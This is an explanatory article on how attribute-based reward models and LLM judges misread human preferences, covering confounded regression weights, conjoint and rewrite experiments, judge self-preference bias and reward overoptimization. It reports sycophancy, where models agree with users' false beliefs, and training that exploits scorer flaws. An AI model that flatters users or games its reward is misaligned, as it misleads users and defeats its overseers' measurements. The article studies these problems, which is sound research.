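*Elliptical Insights* (2013), a geometric treatment of regression, states the general rule. Error in one predictor shrinks that predictor's weight, as may have happened to factual mistakes in Hosking and colleagues' study. It also pushes the other predictor's weight toward the value it would have alone, which here is 0.60, the weight length gets when correctness is omitted. The weight of an omitted attribute therefore moves to whatever correlates with it. This probably explains the heavy penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment, which seems to have been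 a penalty on irrelevance.

More data does not correct the length weight in this example. The standard error would fall from about 0.07 with 100 answers to about 0.007 with 10,000, but the estimate would stay near 0.37 and only look more certain. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulates this problem for psychology, where researchers often use regression to argue that one trait predicts an outcome over and above a related one. False positives were most common when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable, and in some cases the error rate approached 100%. Preference datasets with tens of thousands of pairs and scores from a language model fit both conditions well.

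The example also casts doubt on a result in Go and colleagues' table that looked solid, which is that detail has the second-largest weight with both scorers. People may want detail, but detail is also easy to see, while factuality is hard to check. A regression would therefore shift credit from factuality to detail with either scorer, and the two columns would agree even if people valued detail less than the weights suggest.

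Noise that two scores share can also produce negative weights. Suppose a scorer's factuality score is correctness plus polish, its readability score is polish alone, and raters care only about correctness. Correctness equals the factuality score minus the readability score, so the best prediction of the ratings gives readability a weight of −1, even though raters don't dislike polish. Flan-T5's −0.120 weight on readability could have arisen this way, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

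### Units and rare attributes

Compositional preference models measure each weight per standard deviation of the attribute's scores. This makes weights look comparable across attributes when they may not be, even if each weight is accurate. The printed examples of GPT-3.5's standardized scores are enough to calculate how many standard deviations one point on the ten-point scale represents, and so how much one extra point changes the reward.

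| Attribute | Weight per standard deviation | One mark, in standard deviations | Weight per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.35 | 0.086 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.49 | 0.116 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.32 | 0.059 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 0.47 | 0.020 |

When weights are measured per mark, detail ranks first and readability moves above factuality. Neither order is the true one, because weights per standard deviation show which attributes did most to separate the answers in this dataset, while weights per mark show how much the model's reward rises when an attribute's score improves by one point. Neither probably shows what people value, since a mark of factuality and a mark of readability are not comparable amounts.

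The standard deviation also depends on which answers are in the data, so an attribute's standardized weight can change even when raters' preferences stay the same. Suppose an unsafe answer always has a reward 3 points lower than an otherwise equal safe one, so that it loses about 95% of comparisons with it. If half the answers are unsafe, a yes-or-no safety score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standardized weight of 1.5. If one answer in a hundred is unsafe, the weight is 0.30. At one in a thousand it is 0.09, which would put safety sixth or seventh in the GPT-3.5 column, and the penalty on weights might remove it.

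A small weight is weak evidence that people don't care about an attribute, because the scorer may measure it poorly, a correlated attribute may have received the weight instead, or the answers may have hardly differed on it. Weights also change from one dataset to another. For example, refusals and informal language have conflicting effects.

### Sycophancy in preference data

The best-known conclusion drawn from weights like these concerns sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human preference data encourages it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or better supported. They coded each comparison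 as +1, 0 or −1 and used a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the human choice from all 23 features.

The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a black-box preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the most predictive features. Being truthful also raised an answer's chances of being preferred. The effects were small, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

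Sharma and colleagues checked their weights more carefully than most. They used separate features for agreement with the user's stated views and with the user's implied views, but the two effects were hard to tell apart, so they reported them combined. They refitted the regression on six subsets of the data, and again with each feature removed in turn. Agreement was always among the strongest features, though authoritativeness was stronger in some runs. Removing a feature shows how much the results depend on including it, but it can't reveal the effect of an attribute that was never on the list or correct for GPT-4's errors in judging truthfulness. If GPT-4 often missed falsehoods, some of the weight on truthfulness could have moved to features that are easier to detect, such as agreement.

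A larger problem with reading this weight as a taste for flattery is that users are often right, and an answer that matches a correct belief is simply a good answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It uses a prompted language model to grade whether the user's claim is valid and then score how agreeable each answer is, from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a first check, this grader matched the majority of three human labels in 92% of cases. The study applied it to 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim.

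The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

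Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. In HH-RLHF, the data Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, so the original weight probably reflects a good deal of justified agreement and some flattery. By contrast, LMArena's voters, who judge replies to their own messages, favoured validation most strongly on invalid moral claims, by 23 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected judgments matters, because crowdworkers playing a user, real users and participants in a study of values are doing different tasks.

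Unlike the 2023 regression, these gaps don't control for any other attributes, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was also friendlier or more detailed. Testing whether agreement itself affects choices requires changing only the agreement.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Marketing researchers have long used conjoint analysis to measure what people value. People choose repeatedly between options whose attributes the researcher has varied independently of one another, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute level adds to an option's appeal. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) credits Green and Rao with bringing the method to marketing. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), it is now one of the most widely used tools for measuring preferences.

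Varying attributes independently fixes the problem in the length example. If the researcher assigns correctness and length separately, their correlation is 0, and length gets a weight of 0 even when the correctness score is half noise. The researcher also doesn't need the noisy score, because they chose which answers would be correct.

Conjoint studies are harder to run on an assistant's answers than on products. Most list the attributes of a phone or a flat in a table, but for answers somebody has to write one text that is long and wrong and another that is long and right, with everything else equal. *From Prompts to Preferences* describes a platform on which a language model writes a description from each profile, and a similar tool could write answers. The language model would then have to keep the other attributes fixed. Using language models as the respondents as well would save money,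 but *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that they match human choices fairly well one attribute at a time and much less reliably for combinations of attributes or for individual people. That matters because conjoint studies are meant to measure trade-offs between attributes.

Researchers who study reward models usually edit existing answers instead. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model to change one attribute "and change *nothing* else", then compares the rewards. The model does change other things, and a test with movie reviews shows the consequence. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel on the reward, which should be zero.

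One review that began with a vowel had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. The 2-point difference therefore combines the effect of the first letter with the effect of fixing the typos. To separate them, Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again. This second rewrite is also free of typos and also gets −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0 for the first letter.

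The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and those changes add a fixed amount to the reward. Neither is certain, since a request for more detail may bring in new facts that a request for less detail won't. *BiasReducer* (2026) reserves a separate internal number for changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common, so that the named attributes don't absorb them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that a perfect edit, with no unwanted changes, is intractable for text and uses approximations.

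On real reward models, comparing answers that have an attribute with answers that lack it gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models toward length may be largely an artifact of that simple comparison.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test people as well as reward models. They produced pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per attribute. They also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from the reward models' training data. In those pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had list formatting, 65.5% of the time.

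A regression on the ordinary pairs could easily give jargon a positive weight. In the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of an attribute and being chosen, averaged over the five attributes, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for list formatting, so the preference for list formatting seems genuine.

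However, a causal estimate applies to the particular edit that the researcher made, and a name such as "jargon" covers many possible edits. To add jargon to a sentence about exercise, the rewriter produced "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". People who dislike that phrase may still welcome technical terms in an answer that needs them. Similarly, lengthening an answer with filler is different from lengthening it with more content.

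Edits can also test explanations that a language model proposes. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers that a reward model had scored and asked which behaviours explained the difference. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, expecting a higher reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, expecting a lower reward. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some failures may come from flawed rewrites, since each edit was made only once. Even so, a plausible explanation that fits the pair is often not the reason for the difference in reward.

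### Moving a choice without mattering to anyone

A clean experiment would show that an attribute affects people's choices, but not that they care about it. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that in psychology experiments, random assignment guarantees that some causal path leads from the thing varied to the response, but not that it is the path the researcher had in mind. For example, longer answers might win because people value the added content, or because they take length as a sign of effort.

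In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect. A regression on these choices would give position a large weight. That weight would be causally correct, since moving a pair to the far right would have made shoppers more likely to choose it, but it would not measure what they wanted from stockings.

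The weights people say they use may differ from the weights that best fit their judgments. Psychologists compared the two in studies where experts judged cases described by a handful of cues, using regression to estimate the fitted weights. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people consistently overestimated how much they had relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they had relied on a few major ones. So a rater who claims to have weighed accuracy, tone, clarity and structure may have decided mostly on one of them.

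Stated and fitted weights fail in different ways, so neither should automatically overrule the other. Fitted weights are better evidence of what influenced a person's choices, including things like position and padding, though noise and omitted attributes distort them. Stated weights are poor evidence of those influences but may be better evidence of what the person thinks should count. Where the two agree, as they probably would for refusals of reasonable requests, it is fairly safe to infer values from choices.

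### What raters would endorse

A reward model should presumably reward only those influences on raters that they would still stand by if they knew how they had been swayed. Factual accuracy is the clearest test, because researchers can know when a rater has made a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a truthful reply that explains the error and a sycophantic reply that agrees convincingly. To make the sycophantic reply as persuasive as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic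 reply higher 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers had been persuaded of something false rather than flattered, since the mistaken beliefs were held by the users and not by them. Presumably none of them would endorse "convincing when wrong" as a quality to reward, yet a weighted sum fitted to their choices would put weight on whatever made those replies convincing, such as confidence or apparent thoroughness. The regression would accurately describe sincere choices, but better information would change those choices, which is why Sharma and colleagues recommend helping human raters or combining the judgments of more of them.

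Learned weights can also be too low for attributes people value, since raters can't penalize errors they miss. A developer who manually raises the weight on factuality above its fitted value overrides the raters' choices to serve what they would probably say they want. That seems right for factuality, but it is harder to defend for informal language or list formatting, where raters haven't missed a factual error and the only alternative to their choices is the developer's own taste.

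Even an attribute that nearly everyone would endorse can be a poor one to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a catalogue of 3,602 because they seemed likely to make a language-model judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained a three-billion-parameter model against one rubric that emphasized it and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained to suppress it. Values picked at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The effect of the selected values is modest, and it is closer to a worst case than a typical one because they were chosen for their expected link to sycophancy.

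Most people would say an assistant should be supportive, but they probably mean when the user has a point. A single weight on supportiveness rewards it just as much when the user is wrong.

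## When a language model supplies both the concepts and the judgments

The fitted weights in an attribute-based reward model can misdescribe what people value, but they depend on choices that people made, and the rest of the model may not. A language model can write the list of attributes, score answers on them and, when developers test the finished system, judge whether the answers improved. The circularity objection is that agreement among these steps proves little, because the steps could agree even if the language model's standards were consistent but different from people's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, calls this danger "meta-evaluation drift". Language models that evaluate one another can become consistent among themselves while moving away from human judgment.

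Bravansky and colleagues' system is nearly circular. GPT-4o wrote the attributes, a GPT-4 model scored them, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the selected answers. People's choices entered only through the weights, the accuracy test and the preferred answers the system started from.

The charge covers three loops, and a system can have one without the others.

- **Concept loop:** the language model decides what "helpful" means, and people may mean something else by it.
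- **Scoring loop:** the model that writes a criterion also judges whether answers meet it.
- **Evaluation loop:** developers measure success with the same model or a similar one.

A language model's judgments can be inconsistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven openly available models choose repeatedly between pairs of cities, isotopes, jokes and characters in moral dilemmas. The models often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, in patterns that no single ranking plus random noise could produce. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but the jokes needed about three. A model might therefore apply one standard for "funny" when it writes a criterion and another when it scores answers. Disagreement between these steps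 is a warning sign, but agreement doesn't show that the criterion or the scores are valid.

### Where language models and people differ

The best evidence on the concept loop comes from Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith's *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They compared the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people's choices on 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They used much the same autoencoder method as Movva and colleagues to estimate how each of 32 features changed an answer's win rate with each model and with people. Names for 18 of the features passed a test on other pairs.

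| What the answer does | How the judges differed from people |
|---|---|
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | The effect on win rate was about 4 points lower with Claude and close to people's with the other two |
| Fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | The effect was about 6 points lower with Claude and GPT-5.1 |
| Focuses on concrete structures and measurable processes instead of flexibility or uncertainty | This helped an answer with all three judges and hurt it with people |
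| Talks about personal growth and resilience instead of emotions and empathy | This hurt an answer with both, but by at least 7 points more with the judges |

One of these models might propose "concrete and measurable" as an attribute for advice, score it accurately, and then rate the answers selected for it as better. Every step would agree with the others, even though these raters slightly preferred advice with less of that attribute. A difference from people isn't always an error, though. Many developers would agree with Claude rather than LMArena's voters about refusing harmful requests.

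The named features explain only part of the judges' behaviour. They predicted the three models' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while a neural network trained on the full embeddings reached 0.81 to 0.84. The study also relies on language models for its concepts in a small way, because GPT-5.1 named the features and GPT-5-mini checked the names. A wrong name would mislabel a difference but couldn't create one, since the win rates come from the autoencoder's numbers.

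Wedgwood and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of replies from two Reddit advice forums, r/askacademia and r/legaladvice. It agreed with Reddit users about 30% of the time, compared with about 70% on the general data. In the academic forum, users tended to prefer shorter, informal replies, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, formal ones. In the legal forum, users liked bots' comments that pointed to outside resources. They also liked suggestions such as filing a lawsuit, while GPT-5.1 was more cautious.

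Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-5.1 usually chose the less popular reply. Reversed labels could also produce a figure that far below chance, and the paper doesn't report checking for them. The result needs replication before anyone treats it as a measure of how poorly language models predict what Reddit users like.

People have to supply the meaning of an attribute to break the loop in which a language model defines the attribute and then judges answers by its own definition. A developer could ask raters who have not seen the model's definition to mark a few hundred answers for "helpful" or "concrete" as they understand the word, then compare their marks with the model's. Each answer needs at least two raters, because the comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how much the raters agree.

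### What agreement between judges shows

The three judges agreed with people's choices on 68% to 70.5% of the general pairs and with one another on about 82%. If two judges each matched people 70% of the time and their disagreements with people were independent, they would agree with each other on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. The observed 82% implies that when one judge disagrees with people, another does too about 70% of the time.

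When language model judges agree with each other more often than with people, the cause may be a shared bias, but noisy human votes could produce the same pattern. Suppose every pair has a truly better answer, each judge finds it 90% of the time, and each person finds it 75% of the time, all independently. Two judges would then agree on 82% of pairs, and a judge would agree with a person on 70%. Measuring how often two people agree can distinguish the two explanations. If noisy votes are the cause, as in this example, two people would agree on 62.5% of pairs, less often than a person agrees with a judge.

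*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Three people and five language models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlations between their scores. The last column, the square root of the product of the first two, is the correlation to expect between a judge and a person if both measured the same quality and differed only in noise.

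| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Expected for judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as often as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less often. Noise can't explain that, so the judges must share a standard that people don't. Most of the gap disappears for task quality, which covers constraints that anyone can verify. The size of the gap may be specific to these languages, since language models have probably been trained on less text in them than in English.

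Averaging the scores of more judges moved the result toward the judges' shared standard instead of the human one. In a separate set of community-health answers, training on human labels made judges use more of the scale but hardly brought their scores closer to people's. A panel of language models therefore can't replace the human check on subjective attributes.

### Scoring one's own criteria and one's own family

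When a language model scores answers on a criterion it wrote, its scores may reflect an intended meaning that the wording doesn't express. Two kinds of experiment are relevant, but neither compares a model's scores on its own criteria with its scores on criteria written by others.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different paper from the 2023 one by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a judge follows the written criterion at all. It took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, kept the answers fixed and used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the criteria. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA.

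Some of those failures may not be judging errors. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and its reverse, "advises against seeing a doctor," so the verdict should stay the same. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but only qualitatively. Even so, flip rates this low suggest that the judge often responds to the answer as a whole rather than to the specific criterion, as with a halo effect.

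The other kind of experiment tests whether a judge favours its own answers or those of related models. High ratings alone don't show favouritism, because a judge from a strong family may rate that family's answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, instead hold the answers fixed and change the judge. They had models from four openly available families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. No model judged its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting ties as half a win.

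| Family that wrote the answers | Win share, judge from the same family | Win share, other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi show the same bias once the answers are held fixed, although the obvious measure gives Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none. Controlling for blind human judgments of quality barely changed the family effect. The predictability of the text seems to matter more. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in their own family's answers, and accounting for this cut the effect by 61%.

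Using criteria that code can verify doesn't remove self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took answers that failed a criterion and measured how often each of 12 judges wrongly passed them. For each judge, they divided this error rate on its own answers by the rate on unrelated models' answers. On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On IFEval's instruction-following criteria, the bias was statistically significant for only two judges.

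On HealthBench, GPT-5 favored its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Llama models passed their own failing answers less often than those of other models. Code can't verify most of these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues treated the majority vote of five language models as the truth. The 4 points therefore show that GPT-5 and other models judge GPT-5's answers differently, but they don't show whether people would also disagree with GPT-5.

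Other results on self-preference are mixed too. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, GPT-5.1 chose answers by OpenAI models 12 points more often than people did, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to differences over harmful requests. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, Claude 2 showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how parts of a neural network work, and neither consistently favoured its own family. GPT-5.4 gave its own explanations an average score of 0.48, lower than the 0.58 Gemini gave them.

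Family bias does little harm in best-of-n sampling, because one language model writes all the candidates and they all get the same bonus. It matters when the comparison is between answers from different models, as in a benchmark or a preference dataset with several sources. A bias toward predictable text could still affect the choice among one model's answers.

When a language model scores answers against criteria it wrote, people can check its scoring by marking a sample of the criteria themselves, without knowing which model wrote the answers or the criteria. Code can score any criteria that can be checked automatically. Using a scorer from a different model family than the criterion's writer is cheaper, but Pombal and colleagues found that even a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

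### Claude 2 as the judge of compositional models

GPT-3.5 had scored the attributes for one of Go and colleagues' models, so they had Claude 2 pick the winning answers to avoid "subtle preference leaks". But Claude 2 applied much the same standard. The judging prompt, which they took from earlier work, asked it to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each reply, and four of their thirteen attributes are helpfulness, relevance, factuality and enough detail. These four account for about half of the total absolute weight with GPT-3.5 as scorer, and about a third with Flan-T5.

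The overlap may have favoured the compositional models over the black-box one, which learned from people's choices and never received such a list. It could also help explain why a single question about helpfulness beat the trained black-box model. But the reference model, also a black box, had the highest win rate of all on HH-RLHF, which is evidence against a large effect. And most people asked to judge an answer would probably name similar qualities.

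The main question is whether Claude 2 and the scorer make the same mistakes. Self-preference isn't a concern, because Flan-T5-Large wrote every answer. Suppose a scorer's reward is an answer's value to people plus an unrelated quirk, such as a preference for confident prose, and that the two have the same distribution across answers. An answer whose reward is 2 points above average is then worth, on average, only 1 point more to people, because the quirk accounts for half of the excess. A grader with the same quirk would measure a gain of 2 points. A grader with a different, independent quirk would measure the correct gain of 1 point on average, even if its marks on single answers were no more accurate.

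Replacing GPT-3.5 with Claude 2 therefore helps only to the extent that the two models' quirks are independent, and the errors that newer judges share suggest that they often aren't. Having people choose between the final answers, without knowing which reward model selected them, would avoid this circularity. If people's choices on HH-RLHF showed the same gap as Claude 2's between the Flan-T5 compositional model and the black-box one, about 150 comparisons for each model would have been enough to detect it four times out of five. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many.

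### What fitting weights to human choices repairs

The main reply to the charge of circularity is that the weights are fitted to human choices. If a language model's readability scores were unrelated to what raters chose, the regression would give them a weight near zero, however important the model rated the attribute. This reply is strong for compositional preference models. Fitting can even make use of a judge that disagrees with Reddit's voters 70% of the time, which is as informative as one that agrees 70% of the time because the regression can give its scores a negative weight.

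But a regression can only reject bad attributes, not supply missing ones. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) compared two systems that write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. SPADE chooses its own criteria, while EvalGen lets a person edit the criteria first. On a task of writing product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's caught 49%, and both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. SPADE chose its checks using human grades for all 100 outputs, while EvalGen had only 16 grades, so the extra grades did not make up for poorer criteria.

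On the other task, extracting facts from medical conversations, both methods caught a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used three checks instead of five. Two of the researchers had graded the outputs, and the team also chose EvalGen's criteria. Part of EvalGen's advantage may therefore come from the same team supplying both the criteria and the grades, the same circularity that arises when a language model supplies both.

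Grades don't help either if every candidate check gets the criterion wrong. In a user study of EvalGen, practitioners checked a model that listed the people and things named in tweets, and all of them wanted no hashtags in the output. GPT-4 wrote a check for the hashtag character. That suited a participant who wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol, but not one who wanted the model to skip anything that the tweet mentioned as a hashtag. More grades could not fix this, because all the candidates had the same fault.

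Developers usually don't fit the weights of generated rubrics to human choices. A criterion about limewater applies to one prompt, so there are hardly any choices to fit its weight to. Criteria that apply to many prompts are easier to test. Roy and colleagues, for example, kept only those on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. For rubrics written for single prompts, a developer can still check whether the total scores predict people's choices on a sample of prompts, which tests the rubric generator but not each criterion.

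### Standards that change during grading

These checks treat people's standards as fixed, but people change them as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this "criteria drift". Five of the nine practitioners in its study wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

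*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also reports that users discover and revise criteria by working through outputs, and criticizes tools that have users list every criterion in advance. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that both people and a language model adapted their criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of how much these changes are genuine and how much they are reactions to those particular outputs.

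In the proper-noun example, the two practitioners may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to what GPT-3.5 produced. In the second case, the language model's habits have influenced the human standard, so a human check is no longer fully independent of the model.

A developer can look for this by having people write criteria before they see any answers, revise them while grading, and then regrade the early answers with the revised list. Using answers from several models and from people keeps any one model's habits from setting the norm. A criterion that people relax only after reading one model's answers is suspect. But the list written beforehand isn't necessarily more accurate. Some practitioners who chose criteria before grading regretted it, and one said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

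## Overoptimization of attribute-based rewards

A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and still fail in use. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both search for the answers it scores highest, and those are rarely ordinary. Supporters of attribute-based reward models expect them to withstand more of this search than black-box ones. Their argument needs four claims to hold:

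- A weighted sum has few fitted weights, so it has little room to overfit the preference data.
- The scorers stay accurate on the unusual answers that optimization produces.
- The list of attributes leaves out nothing important.
- Every attribute is a good thing, so raising its score makes an answer better.

If any of these claims is false, optimization can exploit the error. The best-of-n tests by Go and colleagues are mostly about overfitting, while rubric experiments from 2026 are about the other three claims.

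### How true quality rises and then falls

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from Gao and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3 models in 2022. A reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for human labellers and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

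Two formulas fitted the curves. In both, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

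Best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and best-of-256 about 4.5. According to the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that value. If the peak comes at best-of-16, best-of-256 loses a third of the gain and best-of-4,200 loses roughly all of it. In that case, a test that stopped at n = 16, as Go and colleagues' did with GPT-3.5 as scorer, would miss the fall.

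Reinforcement learning can diverge much further than best-of-n sampling, because without a penalty on drift, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Under best-of-n, divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers per prompt.

Gao and colleagues, however, advise against comparing the two methods by nats, because reinforcement learning uses far more of them than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Measured by the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Best-of-256 is therefore probably a mild test, but it can't be converted into a number of training steps.

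Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Aouad and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

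### Few weights to overfit

Go and colleagues' results support the claim about overfitting, since compositional models fitted to separate halves of the data agreed with each other much more than black-box models did. But having few parameters doesn't in itself protect a reward model from overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores than smaller ones trained on the same 90,000 pairs. In the 2024 study, lower-capacity models relied more on simple features such as length.

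Fitting only a few weights also helps because a prompted scorer's errors are fixed before anyone collects preferences, so random quirks in the preference data can't add to them. This advantage is largest when data are scarce. Gao and colleagues' proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, while compositional models became consistent after about 500.

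Rubrics usually come with weights for their criteria, so a developer has no weights to fit and therefore none to overfit. Training on rubrics can still lead to overoptimization.

### Scorers under pressure

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether scorers remain reliable when a model is trained on their scores. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on criteria from RubricHub, with about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. They trained twice on each subject and changed only the scorer. The weak scorer was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong scorer was GPT-OSS-120B, which is much more expensive to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its grades did not affect training.

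Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the scorer had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. This isolates the recent effects of training by excluding criteria that the model already met at the start.

| | Weak scorer | Strong scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
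| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score, medical model, before training | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| HealthBench score, medical model, at its peak | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
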